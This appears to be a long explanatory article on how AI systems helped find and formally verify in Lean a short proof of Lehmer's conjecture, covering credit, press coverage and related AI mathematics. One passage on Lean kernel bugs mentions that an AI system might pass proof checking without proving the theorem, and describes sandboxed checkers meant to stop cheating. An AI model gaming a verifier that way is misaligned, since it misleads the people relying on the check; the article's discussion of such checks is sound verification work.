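Harmonic reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but it now promotes Aristotle mainly for checking software. Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, describes how the system translates a customer's code into Lean and proves that the code has the required properties. In one case study, Aristotle found chip-design bugs that appear only after 110,000 clock cycles.

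Harmonic's promise that "a result never rests on the AI being right" holds for the proof, because Lean checks it. But if a customer describes a property in plain English, Aristotle also writes the theorem, and Lean cannot check whether that theorem matches the description.

Such translations are still difficult for AI systems. In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) tested systems on 771 theorems with proofs that had no public Lean version. A translation counted as correct only if it also kept the original meaning. Ganesh's own system did this for 36.7 per cent of the theorems within four attempts, and Aristotle did worse. These results are a good reason to read the final statement in Verhoeff's project, but they are a poor guide to the chance of an error there, because people and other AI systems could compare Aristotle's output with a detailed written proof and correct it over many rounds.

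### Two packages and the bridges between them

Aristotle wrote the hypercube proof and Stachowiak's theorem as separate packages. Each assumed one result without proof, and a third layer of code proves both results and connects the two packages.

| Layer | Lines of Lean | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube package | 10,800 | The cases with no odd count or one odd count | Cycles for rows with exactly two odd counts |
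| Stachowiak package | 8,300 | Stachowiak's theorem | Paths for two colours that both have odd counts |
| Bridges and preliminaries | 18,700 | Both assumed results, and the complete theorem | Nothing further |

The total is about 37,700 lines; the rounded figures add up to slightly more.

The hypercube package contains all the main steps of the written proof, from the cycles inside the hypercubes and the linking tree to the shifted stutters and the grid for (2j,2,1). When one count is odd, the proof also needs Stachowiak's cycles for the last-colour blocks. The package assumes that these cycles exist, so its theorem has the form "if these cycles exist, then the non-stutters have a Hamiltonian cycle".

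The Stachowiak package follows the 1992 article through all twelve lemmas. The article cites the 1984 result of Eades, Hickey and Read on two colours with odd counts, and the package's theorem assumes this result.

The third layer starts with two colours. It proves by induction that the required paths exist, which removes the condition from Stachowiak's theorem. Stachowiak's theorem then supplies the cycles that the hypercube package needs. In outline, with simplified names, the chain looks like this:

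```
twoColours : PathsForTwoColours
stachowiak : PathsForTwoColours → CyclesForTwoOddCounts
hypercubes : CyclesForTwoOddCounts → CyclesForOneOddCount

hypercubes (stachowiak twoColours) : CyclesForOneOddCount
```

In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The last line applies two such functions in turn, and the result is a proof without conditions.

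The hypercube package has its own definitions of the stutters and the neighbour-swap graph, and Verhoeff reports that the third layer also proves that these agree with the definitions in the article. This layer is the largest of the three, partly because it also includes the preliminary results about stutters and part of an existing project library.

The main uncertainty in the written proof was its reliance on cycles that the Python tests could check only for small rows. The Stachowiak package proves the general case in Lean, so the result no longer depends on the 1992 article being correct.

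### The final check

Verhoeff reports that the whole development compiles without a "sorry", and that the main theorem uses exactly the three standard axioms.

The list of axioms also rules out a common shortcut for large calculations, in which Lean runs a calculation as an ordinary compiled program and accepts the answer without having the kernel check it. In Lean 4.28.0, the version Verhoeff used, such a calculation adds an axiom to the list. The list contains no such axiom, so the kernel must have checked the small cases that the general argument doesn't cover, such as (2,2,1).

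The list of axioms doesn't show a theorem's conditions, however. The hypercube package on its own could have passed the same check with Stachowiak's cycles still assumed as a condition. A reader therefore also has to check that the main theorem has no such condition. Verhoeff describes this theorem as a proof of the reformulated conjecture, so its only conditions should be that the row has at least two colours and does not belong to either exceptional family.

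The kernel can have bugs too. On 28 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, according to the release notes, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The resulting false proof shows no extra axioms. The bug affects all earlier versions, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, and these include 4.28.0. In September, the developers fixed three more kernel problems that they had found with the help of AI, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

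The July bug is very unlikely to affect Verhoeff's proof. Exploiting it takes a special program that runs while Lean builds the proof, and a proof about swapping objects in a row doesn't need one. Still, the official advice is to treat AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as if they might be malicious, because an AI system might find a way to pass the check without proving the theorem. Verhoeff is moving the code to a current version of Lean. If the proof still compiles there, the known bugs will no longer be a concern.

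### 100,000 lines and 37,700 lines

The Lean version of the long proof had more than 100,000 lines. The new Lean version is less than two-fifths as long, but the written proof shrank much more, from between 150 and 200 pages to fewer than 30. One reason for the difference is that the written proof can cite Stachowiak's theorem in a few lines, while the Lean version includes an 8,300-line proof of it.

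Line counts are a poor measure of how good an idea is. Hales reports that the company Math Inc. used AI to generate about 500,000 lines for a theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and that pruning later reduced this to about 200,000. The pruning involved no new mathematical idea, yet the proportional reduction was almost the same as between Verhoeff's two proofs. The count also depends on how much Mathlib already contains and on how wordy the AI model's code is. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, needed about 270,000 lines for a 145-page article on diffusion, or about 1,900 lines per page. Verhoeff's short proof comes to at least 1,250 lines per page, and the long one to perhaps 500 to 700.

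A shorter Lean proof doesn't provide more certainty either, because the kernel checks every step of a long proof as strictly as every step of a short one. But shorter code compiles faster, is easier to move to a new version of Lean, and gives people less to read if they want to reuse parts of it. The 10,800 lines of the hypercube package are probably the best indication of how much code the new ideas required, but Verhoeff gives no comparable figure for the long proof.

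### What a person still has to read

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions mean what people think they mean. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a simple example. Someone might try to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by writing that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

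Lehmer's problem has a similar trap. Verhoeff's preprint allows a colour to occur zero times. Taken literally, this makes (2,1,0) a row of three colours with one odd count. The theorem then requires a Hamiltonian cycle through its non-stutters, which is impossible because there are only two, 010 and 100. A human reader understands that an absent colour should not count, but the Lean definition has to make this explicit.

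A mistake of this kind would have come to light, because nobody can prove a false theorem in Lean. A mistake that makes the theorem too weak is more dangerous. If the definition of a row accidentally allowed only rows of even length, for example, the theorem would still be true and the list of axioms would look the same. Only someone who read the definition would notice that the theorem left out rows of odd length.

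To understand the main theorem, readers need only a few definitions, namely those of colour counts, arrangements, neighbour swaps, stutters, Hamiltonian cycles and the two exceptional families. By comparison, Xena estimates that the definitions behind a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups take up 5,600 lines. Hypercubes and stitches appear only in the proof of Verhoeff's theorem, so readers who just want to know what the theorem means can skip them.

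The Lean proof does not guarantee that every sentence of the written proof is correct. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) formalised a number theory article without any AI, found many errors and omissions in its argument, and repaired them in the Lean version. Verhoeff does not say whether the formalisation led to corrections in his preprint. Each of the two packages comes with a *blueprint*, a document that links every mathematical statement to the matching Lean code, so readers can compare the mathematics with the code step by step.

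### From the Lean theorem to Lehmer's question

The main Lean theorem is Verhoeff's reformulated conjecture about cycles through the non-stutters. Lehmer asked for a route through all the arrangements, with spurs where necessary. Most of the steps from Verhoeff's version to Lehmer's are also in Lean.

| Step | What Verhoeff reports about Lean |
|---|---|
| Non-stutters have a Hamiltonian cycle outside the exceptional families | Proved; this is the main theorem |
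| No non-stutter is next to two stutters | Proved, since the distance between two stutters is always a multiple of 4 |
| A path or cycle through the non-stutters gives a route of Lehmer's kind | Proved |
| Two colours with an odd count have a path | Proved |
| Rows (2k,1,1) have a path | Not listed |
| Rows (2k,1,1) have no cycle | Proved in the Stachowiak package |
| Every row has a route of Lehmer's kind | Not listed as a single theorem |

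The path for (2k,1,1) is therefore the only part of Lehmer's conjecture that Verhoeff does not explicitly describe as formalised. It may follow from results already in the Stachowiak package, whose source article covers these rows. The written proof takes the path from earlier work, so this gap in the description of the Lean code does not affect the proof of the conjecture. Verhoeff also does not list a Lean proof that two-colour rows with an odd count have no cycle, but the conjecture does not need that result.

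Lean code fairly often proves something other than an article's main claim. Of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026, about 290 came with Lean code, and in around 38 of these the code did not state the main theorem, according to Xena. Verhoeff's case is much better, since the Lean theorem is the main theorem of his article and Lehmer's conjecture follows from it by a short argument.

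### A separate file for the statement

Some mathematicians now make the statement easier to check by publishing it in a separate file. This *challenge file* contains the definitions and the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, a program called Comparator then confirms that the full proof proves exactly the same statement, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Comparator builds the submitted code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the code cannot tamper with the challenge file. It can also have a second, independently written kernel check the proof.

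A related result about swapping neighbours also has a Lean proof. In *Cutoff for the adjacent transposition shuffle on a cycle*, Colin Defant (2026) of the AI company Axiom Math determined how long it takes to mix cards arranged in a circle when only neighbouring cards may trade places. The public code includes a challenge file for the main theorem. The Lean proof also proves the results that the article takes from the literature, much as Verhoeff's includes Stachowiak's theorem.

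Axiom Math also offers a faster tool for comparing a proof with a given statement, but the company warns in *verify proof* that a determined cheater could fool it. For code from an untrusted source, the company recommends tools that run the proof in isolation.

Verhoeff does not mention a challenge file. One for Lehmer's conjecture could be short, especially if it used Lehmer's own wording. It would have to define arrangements, neighbour swaps and routes with spurs, and state that every row has such a route. Stutters and the two exceptional families would not appear. A proof that passed this test would also settle whether the path for (2k,1,1) is in the Lean code.

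### Rebuilding the proof

Verhoeff says the Lean code accompanies the article, but the preprint gives no address for a public repository. As of early December 2026, nobody outside the project appears to have reported rebuilding the proof.

The preprint specifies the exact versions of Lean and Mathlib, which is important because code written for one version often fails to compile with another. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who believe they have proved a theorem in Lean, advises them to publish a complete project that others can build, and to have a Lean expert confirm the statement if it is not already in Mathlib.

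Neither should be difficult here. The Xena post reports that compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Verhoeff's code is more than 300 times shorter, so an ordinary computer should be enough.

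## Who did what: Verhoeff, Bakker and the AI systems

The formal proof doesn't settle who deserves credit, because Lean accepts a correct proof no matter who found it. The best source on credit is a note on authorship near the end of Verhoeff's preprint, where he lists what three AI systems did and describes his own work. His acknowledgements add the part played by Anton Bakker, who had dared him to take up the problem again. The IO+ article, Omroep Brabant's *TU/e-wiskundige lost zestig jaar oud probleem op met AI* (2026) and Baijens's *AI in de wiskunde* (2026) all draw on the same TU/e press release, so they count as one source where they agree.

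| Task | Who did it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Asking whether a route always exists | D. H. Lehmer | Lehmer's 1965 article |
| Restating the question with stutters as spur tips | Verhoeff | Verhoeff's 2017 article |
| Reviving the problem in March 2026 | Bakker | Acknowledgements |
| Working out the long proof | Verhoeff with earlier Claude models | Acknowledgements |
| Asking for a short proof | Bakker or Verhoeff | Acknowledgements (Bakker); press reports (Verhoeff) |
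| Finding the two central ideas | Claude Opus 5.5 | Authorship note, press reports |
| Developing and auditing the short proof | Claude Opus 5.5, in rounds with several agents | Authorship note |
| Programming the tests | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Authorship note, press reports |
| Writing the two main Lean packages | Aristotle | Authorship note |
| Connecting the Lean packages | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Authorship note |
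| Preparing the article | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Authorship note |
| Setting the direction, making decisions, supervising | Verhoeff | Authorship note |
| Taking responsibility for the contents | Verhoeff | Authorship note |

Aristotle's two packages make up only about half of the 37,700 lines of Lean, although IO+, Omroep Brabant and Verhoeff, in his acknowledgements, credit the Lean work to Aristotle. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the bridges in the other half, which also contains part of an existing project library. Verhoeff doesn't say who wrote that library. Some of it may date from the long route, because he describes the Lean version he used as that of "the original formalization".

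It is harder to tell who wrote the article's prose. "Preparation" could mean anything from typesetting to drafting every paragraph. Verhoeff writes that the text rederives Opus 5.5's proof in the article's own notation, and that he made the editorial decisions. He may have written the text himself or corrected a draft by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

### Who asked for the short proof

The acknowledgements name Bakker as the person who asked Opus 5.5 for a simple proof, while the press reports name Verhoeff. The acknowledgements are probably better evidence, because Verhoeff wrote them in the first person to thank Bakker, and people seldom give away credit by accident. A press officer writing about one mathematician could easily leave out a second person. The acknowledgements can still be wrong, though, since the same paragraph dates the release of Opus 4.7 about a month too early.

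Both versions could be true. Bakker may have typed the first request, perhaps as another dare, and Verhoeff may then have written the fuller brief, with its instructions to study failure patterns and look for untried representations. The preprint describes that brief but doesn't identify its writer. But this reading fits poorly with Verhoeff's statement that he supervised every session, unless he was sitting next to Bakker when the search for a short proof began or was counting only the later sessions.

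The discrepancy leaves it unclear how much expertise went into the prompt. Bakker has no other known part in the mathematics, so a one-sentence request from him would have given the model little beyond the problem. A brief from Verhoeff could have drawn on his nine years of thinking about stutters and six months of failed shortcuts.

It is also unclear what the model could read. Verhoeff did not give it the long proof, but the agents may have had a summary or a folder of old programs. A list of failed approaches would only have saved the model time, but a remark that dominoes looked promising would have hinted at the answer.

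### What "autonomously" can mean here

Verhoeff told IO+ that "the shorter proof was produced autonomously", unlike the long one, which he had developed with the models. But in the authorship note he writes that he "made all mathematical and editorial decisions". Taken literally, these statements cannot both describe the same stage of the work, because searching for a proof requires constant mathematical decisions, such as which representation to try, which lemma to aim for and when to give up.

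The statements are consistent if they describe different periods of the project. Opus 5.5 could have found the two ideas within a few hours without any mathematical help. Over the following days, Verhoeff could have read the results, asked for another round, chosen which version to keep and decided to rely on Stachowiak's theorem instead of proving it again. His authorship note describes the whole project, and his claim there to have made the decisions is plausible.

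On this reading, "autonomously" means that nobody supplied a mathematical idea between the request and the discovery. People were still involved, since Opus 5.5 did not choose Lehmer's problem, decide that a second, shorter proof was worth having, or arrange for another company's system to check the result in Lean.

### Which ideas were already there

The short proof combines published ideas with others that Verhoeff presents as new.

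| Idea | Origin |
|---|---|
| Using the stutters as spur tips | Verhoeff, 2017 |
| Splicing two cycles where they run side by side | Stachowiak, 1992; Verhoeff used it again in 2017 |
| Splitting the arrangements by their last colour | Verhoeff, 2017 |
| Hamiltonian cycles in hypercubes | The Gray code, from a 1953 patent |
| Joining many cycles along a tree | Earlier work, including the short proof of the middle levels theorem |
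| Grouping the arrangements of Lehmer's problem into hypercubes | Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 |
| A linking tree of border swaps that share no arrangement | Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 |
| Using shifted stutters to join arbitrary cycles | The 2026 proof |

Verhoeff credits two ideas to Opus 5.5 by name, and the shifted stutters are not among them. But he writes that the model developed the rest of the proof, so it probably found them too, though he may have suggested them in a later round.

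Some of the older work came close to the new ideas. Verhoeff's 2017 article compares the numbers of even and odd arrangements by pairing each non-stutter with the one obtained by flipping its first mixed domino. Each pair forms one edge of a hypercube, and flipping any of the mixed dominoes, not just the first, produces the whole hypercube.

The back-and-forth walk through a hypercube has a forerunner too. In his 2017 proof for two colours with odd counts, Verhoeff considered all the arrangements that end in a mixed domino. For (3,3), the four objects in front of this domino form an arrangement of (2,2), so there are two copies of the (2,2) graph, one ending in 01 and the other in 10. A single cycle can weave between the copies:

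010101, 001101, 001110, 010110, 011010, 011001, 101001, 110001, 110010, 101010, 100110, 100101, and back to 010101.

The first four objects go once round the square of (2,2), with detours to its stutters 0011 and 1100. The last domino flips at every stop, or at the far end of the detour if the stop has one. A lemma in the 2017 article covers any two matching cycles of even length and allows the choice of one line that must appear in the result. Opus 5.5's cycles flip the last mixed domino in the same regular way and also allow the choice of one other line.

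Hypercubes of this kind are also familiar from group theory. Swaps of separate pairs of positions do not affect each other, so performing them in every combination always produces a hypercube. The preprint's conclusion describes the hypercubes as the orbits of a "parabolic subgroup", which here means all the rearrangements that a chosen set of neighbour swaps can produce.

In hindsight, the hypercubes were close to what Verhoeff had already published, but neither he nor the students who worked on the problem at Eindhoven found them in nine years. The linking tree seems the larger advance, because it guarantees suitable places for the rung stitches, which do most of the joining. Verhoeff had no such guarantee for his cycles in 2017.

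Opus 5.5 almost certainly got the 2017 reformulation from its training or from the brief, because the theorem it proved is about the non-stutters. If it also got the rest of that article, it could build on the lemma about matching cycles. This would not make the proof less original than most human proofs, which also build on earlier articles.

### The case for the AI and the case for Verhoeff

The argument that the AI solved the problem starts with the two ideas that supplied the missing step. The short proof depends on both, and Verhoeff credits them to Opus 5.5, although he had the most to gain from claiming them. His own work that year had gone in a different direction. The model also turned the ideas into a complete argument and checked it for errors, and other AI systems then wrote the programs and the Lean code. No published account mentions a person contributing a lemma or construction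 to the new all-even proof in September.

By custom in pure mathematics, a doctoral student can be the sole author of a proof even if a supervisor suggested the problem, explained which approaches had failed and read every draft. If Opus 5.5 were a student, few people would object to saying that it had solved Lehmer's conjecture.

There is also a good case that Verhoeff led the work. He had turned Lehmer's loose question into a precise one, and the hypercubes are useful mainly because of his choice of spur tips, since the stutters are exactly the hypercubes that consist of a single point. He kept going after the failed attempt in March and was not satisfied with a correct but very long proof. He also knew the literature well enough to judge whether the argument was sound, what it could take from Stachowiak and whether it was new. Someone without this background might not have known what to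 do with the same two ideas.

On the published evidence, Opus 5.5 deserves credit for the mathematical ideas in the short proof, and Verhoeff deserves credit for the project. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Verhoeff himself, which is its main weakness. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate the model's part, but he could have forgotten a remark that steered the model.

### Knuth and "Claude's Cycles"

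Donald Knuth, whose textbook contains Lehmer's question as an exercise, had a similar experience half a year earlier. *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes how an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, solved much of a problem he had been working on for several weeks. The problem, which also concerns Hamiltonian cycles, has m³ points, each labelled with three numbers i, j and k from 0 to m−1. Three one-way lines leave each point, and each line leads to the point reached by raising one of the numbers by 1, with m−1 going back to 0. The task is to divide all the lines into three cycles that each visit every point.

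Knuth had solved the case m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16. Stappers then gave Claude the problem in Knuth's wording and told it to record its progress in a file after every program it ran.

Claude worked through 31 numbered explorations in about an hour. It tried simple formulas and computer searches, then sorted the points into layers by the remainder s that i+j+k leaves on division by m. After exploration 25 it concluded that searching could produce solutions but not a general rule. In exploration 30 it went back to a solution from ten explorations earlier, and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one of the three numbers. That led to a rule for all odd m. For one of the three cycles, it is:

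- If s = 0, raise i if j = m−1, and otherwise raise k.
- If s is between 0 and m−1, raise k if i = m−1, and otherwise raise j.
- If s = m−1, raise j if i is greater than 0, and otherwise raise k.

For m = 3, this cycle includes the stretch 022, 002, 000, 001, 011. Stappers tested Claude's program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and it worked each time.

Knuth supplied the proof. In this cycle, i changes only when s = 0 and j = m−1, so the points with the same i are consecutive, and Knuth only had to show that each of these groups is complete. For i = 0, k increases by 2 at each visit to the layer s = 0. Steps of 2 reach every remainder modulo m only if m is odd, so the argument does not carry over to even m. Knuth also showed that exactly 760 solutions of the same general type, including the one Claude had found, work for all odd m above 1.

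In Knuth's case, Opus 4.6 found a construction that Stappers could test, but Knuth had to prove that it always works. In Verhoeff's project, Opus 5.5 found the ideas and also developed the proof. Knuth's sole authorship is therefore easier to explain, since he posed the problem, proved the theorem and wrote the article.

Knuth also reports that Stappers had to restart Claude when it stopped on random errors, which lost some of the earlier search results, and to remind it repeatedly to document its progress. Claude found solutions for m = 4, 6 and 8 but no general rule. When Stappers asked it to continue with the even case, it eventually could no longer write and run its programs correctly. According to a slide presentation also called *Claude's Cycles* (2026), the even case was later solved with GPT models.

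Sceptics pointed to the human help Claude received. In *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper*, the blogger vaibhawvipul (2026) argues that 31 explorations under manual supervision are not autonomous research, and adds that Stappers gave Claude his data for m up to 16. Knuth's article describes Stappers's solutions but doesn't confirm that he gave them to Claude, which found its own solution for m = 3 by computer search.

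Guninski (2026), in *[OT] AI Claude solves open problem unsolved by Knuth*, shared with a mathematical software mailing list a news report that Claude had solved the problem "independently". Michael Orlitzky asked in reply what a monthly subscription to Donald Knuth costs. The joke is fair for the proof of that problem, but it fits Lehmer's conjecture less well, because there Opus 5.5 developed the proof and Lean checked it.

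Supervision can mean restarting a program and reminding it to keep notes, which contributes no mathematical ideas. Verhoeff says he supervised every session, but that could mean he corrected the mathematics throughout, or that he mainly started runs and read the output.

### Records that would settle the question

Knuth's article includes a record of the search, which Verhoeff's lacks. Stappers made Claude keep a progress file, so Knuth can quote that instruction and trace the solution through its dead ends, including the near miss in exploration 27. Readers can also see that the layers first appeared in exploration 15.

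The most useful record for Lehmer's conjecture would be the complete, timestamped transcript of the session in which the hypercubes first appeared, including the original request. It would show whether Bakker or Verhoeff started the session, and whether the idea of hypercubes came up before anyone had mentioned grouping arrangements by their dominoes. If it did, the word "autonomously" would be justified; otherwise, the credit would have to be shared.

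Several other records would help with the later rounds:

- The files that the agents could open, and a log of those they did open, would show how much of the long route reached Opus 5.5.
- Verhoeff's messages between rounds would show what his mathematical decisions were. A message that says only "check this again" is very different from one that repairs a lemma.
- The first complete draft, compared with the published text, would show how much of the argument came later and from whom.
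- Any failed or abandoned sessions in September would show whether the proof came from one request or from the best of many.

AI companies sometimes publish part of this information. Anthropic lists the roles of 60 subagents, or agents assigned parts of a larger task, in its account of Claude's work on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to them, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Anthropic also mentions that Claude was sceptical at first and reached the result after some encouraging prompts. A similar count for Lehmer's conjecture would make Verhoeff's phrase "multi-agent proof effort" much more informative, but it would not show what people wrote in the prompts.

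### Why Verhoeff is the only named author

Opus 5.5 found both central ideas of the article, which would normally make a person one of its authors. It is not listed as one, and the rules for scientific publishing are enough to explain why. arXiv, the website that hosts the preprint, announced in January 2023 that articles should not list generative AI tools as authors. Authors should report significant use of such tools in the article, and everyone who signs it takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced.

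Publishers adopted similar rules around the same time. Springer Nature, which publishes the journal where Verhoeff's 2017 article appeared, announced that language models do not meet its authorship criteria because nobody can hold them accountable for the work. The Committee on Publication Ethics, an organisation that advises journals, gave the same reason in February 2023. It added that AI tools are not legal persons, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or sign copyright agreements.

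All these rules base authorship on responsibility. They would exclude Opus 5.5 even if it had produced every line of the proof without human help, so Verhoeff's name on the article is no evidence of who had the ideas. In his note, he takes responsibility for the contents but credits the central ideas to Opus 5.5. He also calls himself the "lead author", which is unusual in an article with no other authors and may reflect how he sees the AI systems' share of the work.

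Posing a question, even at exactly the right moment, usually earns thanks rather than authorship, which may explain why Bakker is not listed as an author. The rules on AI don't exclude him, since he is a person and could take responsibility. Stappers did more for Knuth's problem, where he prompted Claude and tested its program, and he is not an author of that article either. The makers of the slides on that problem gave credit more freely, listing Knuth and Claude Opus 4.6 side by side on the title page for *Claude's Cycles*.

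## How TU/e, Omroep Brabant and others reported it

TU/e announced the proof in a press release on 8 October 2026, eight days after the date on Verhoeff's preprint. Three other outlets reported it within three days, all relying on the release.

Omroep Brabant, the regional broadcaster, published its article the same afternoon and named TU/e as its source. IO+ published English and Dutch versions on 9 October, with a note that the text was based on the release. On 11 October Baijens posted a shortened version on the Dutch website Beste-ID and referred readers to TU/e for the rest.

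The wording also suggests that these reports drew on the release. Baijens's article and IO+'s Dutch version, *Hoe deze wiskundige AI zag uitgroeien van knecht tot grootmeester* (2026), share several passages almost word for word. Every remark by Verhoeff that Omroep Brabant or Baijens quotes also appears in IO+, and all three give the same rounded figures for the length of the proofs. None of them quotes a mathematician from outside the project who had read the proof. Their agreement therefore adds no evidence beyond the release, which itself probably relied on what Verhoeff told the press office.

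The outlets made small changes of their own. Omroep Brabant explains that a preprint is an article without an official review. The summary of Baijens's article calls Verhoeff a *hoogleraar*, a full professor, but he was an assistant professor before he retired. IO+ puts "Proof that AI is advancing at a remarkable pace" in quotation marks as a subheading, but in the text Verhoeff says this only of AI's mathematical abilities.

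### Differences from the preprint

| Point | Press reports | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the long proof | About 150 pages | Almost 200 pages |
| Status of the long proof | Verhoeff's first solution | Unpublished |
| Lean version of the short proof | About 35,000 lines | About 37,700 lines |
| Time spent working with AI | "The past year", according to IO+ | About half a year |
| Request for a short proof | From Verhoeff | From Anton Bakker |
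| Work on the proof after the first few hours | Programs and Lean code | Also several rounds of writing, recomputing and refereeing by AI agents |
| Stachowiak's theorem | Not mentioned | Essential to the proof |
| Detours | "Predetermined" in Lehmer's conjecture | Left open by Lehmer, fixed by Verhoeff in 2017 |
| Kind of route | A round tour in every case | Sometimes only a route with two separate ends |

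The difference in page counts hardly matters, because the short proof is far shorter than either. The two Lean figures differ by about 7 per cent, and the press office may have used an earlier count or rounded down.

More importantly, none of the reports mentions that the long proof is unpublished, so readers could easily assume that mathematicians can compare the two proofs. Nobody outside the project can check how long the first one was, or whether a good editor could have halved it.

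Leaving out Stachowiak's theorem makes the AI's share look larger than it was, because the theorem alone settles about half of the colour counts in Verhoeff's main test run. Comparing the two proofs is still fair, because the long proof dealt with the same open cases and presumably relied on the theorem too.

IO+ leaves out the rounds of work between the two core ideas and the programs and Lean code, so a reader could conclude that Opus 5.5 finished the proof in an afternoon. Leaving out Bakker changes who gets credit for the request.

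The word "predetermined" in IO+ looks harmless, but it gives Lehmer credit for Verhoeff's main contribution before 2026, the choice of the stutters.

The reports also wrongly say that the route can always return to its start. With five dancers in white and one in black, the dancer in black can only move along the row. The six patterns therefore form a line, and a route that shows each pattern once must start at one end and finish at the other. Lehmer's conjecture allows this. Omroep Brabant avoids the mistake by asking only whether every line-up can appear exactly once.

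### The calculator, computer algebra and AI

The press reports also contain opinions that are not in the preprint. Verhoeff told IO+ that AI is changing mathematics far more profoundly than the calculator did in the 1970s or computer algebra (software that works with formulas, for example by factorising an expression or solving an equation exactly) did in the 1980s. "We cannot afford to simply let things take their course," he said. He believes that TU/e and other universities must rethink how they teach mathematics and do research.

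His own project supports the comparison. A calculator or a computer algebra system carries out a method a person has chosen. Either could work out that (2,2,2) has 84 non-stutters, but a mathematician would still have to find the reason a Hamiltonian cycle passes through them. In September 2026, Opus 5.5 found that reason. However, one problem in combinatorics can't show that the whole field is changing. The reports also mention no specific changes Verhoeff would make to a course or a research programme.

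Jim Portegies, another mathematician at TU/e, imagines an institute that trains students without AI. He describes it in *Wiskunde op zijn kop door AI* (2026), an article in Vox magazine by the Dutch higher-education news agency HOP. He sees a fair amount of evidence that people learn better without AI, and thinks other mathematicians and companies would be keen to hire the graduates.

In the same article, Robbert Dijkgraaf, a theoretical physicist and former Dutch education minister, says that students can set a group of AI agents to work on a task but still have to learn to understand what the agents are doing and to judge their answers. Verhoeff could draw on years of his own work when he judged the short proof. A student who starts with Opus 5.5 would have to acquire that judgement in some other way, which is an argument for at least some training without AI.

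Other Dutch mathematicians disagree about how AI will affect their profession. Jeroen Zuiddam of the research centre QuSoft in Amsterdam expects AI to give mathematicians access to parts of the subject they don't know, and thinks the world may need more mathematicians. Piet Lammers of Sorbonne University in Paris is not taking on new doctoral students for now, despite a recent European grant of 1.4 million euros, because he doesn't know whether they have a future.

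### Portegies's warning about convincing mistakes

In June, before Opus 5.5 existed, Portegies warned that an AI-generated proof can look flawless and still be wrong. *AI in math* (Vels, 2026) reports that Portegies uses language models himself to explore ideas, and compares them to a colleague who thinks quickly but isn't always right. He worries about journals in particular. Reviewers used to rely on authors to make sure their articles were correct, which left time to consider whether the results were interesting. Now that more manuscripts are AI-assisted, someone has to check every step, and Portegies doubts that reviewers will always do so.

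Verhoeff's project addresses much of this concern. Lean checks every step of the reasoning, so a fluent but faulty argument would not have passed. His preprint also follows the main advice to researchers in the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI by an international group of mathematicians. That advice is to disclose how they use AI, cite sources carefully and have a human take responsibility for the result.

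The declaration also calls for governments to invest in public alternatives to commercial AI. Portegies recommends considering local models, since many tasks don't need the most powerful model. Verhoeff followed this advice only in part. He used an open-weight model for the programming, but the ideas came from a closed commercial one.

One of Portegies's remarks from June now looks too cautious. He said that breakthroughs often come from a new language or framework that suddenly makes a problem simpler, and that he did not yet see AI producing such fundamental innovations. Three months later, Opus 5.5's division into hypercubes simplified Lehmer's problem in this way. It is a modest example, because hypercubes are a standard tool.

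### OpenAI's hundreds of results

OpenAI published a collection of AI-generated mathematics on 6 October, two days before TU/e's press release. IO+ writes that OpenAI released hundreds of proofs "without warning", while Verhoeff worked closely with AI on a single problem. The contrast probably came from the press office, since Verhoeff's preprint is older than OpenAI's release.

"Without warning" is an exaggeration. According to Plus Maths, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, on 8 September. On 21 September OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the same model had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems, and that the company was discussing how to inform mathematicians. The size of the October release still surprised many people.

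The other half of the contrast fits Verhoeff's long proof better than his short one. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Verhoeff's short proof also began with a request for a model to solve the problem from scratch, but several agents then worked on it.

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting 722 papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) treats each group as one problem. By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63 per cent of these problems and settle special cases of another 27 per cent. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's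 service for demanding users. Lehmer's conjecture is not on OpenAI's list.

Verhoeff criticised the release, telling IO+ that almost nothing on the list was familiar to him as a mathematician and that it seemed "truly esoteric". He also questioned how so many results advance mathematics, and said he had heard that the papers were not very accessible. Omroep Brabant broadened his first remark into a claim that the problems are hardly known even among mathematicians.

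#### Are the problems esoteric?

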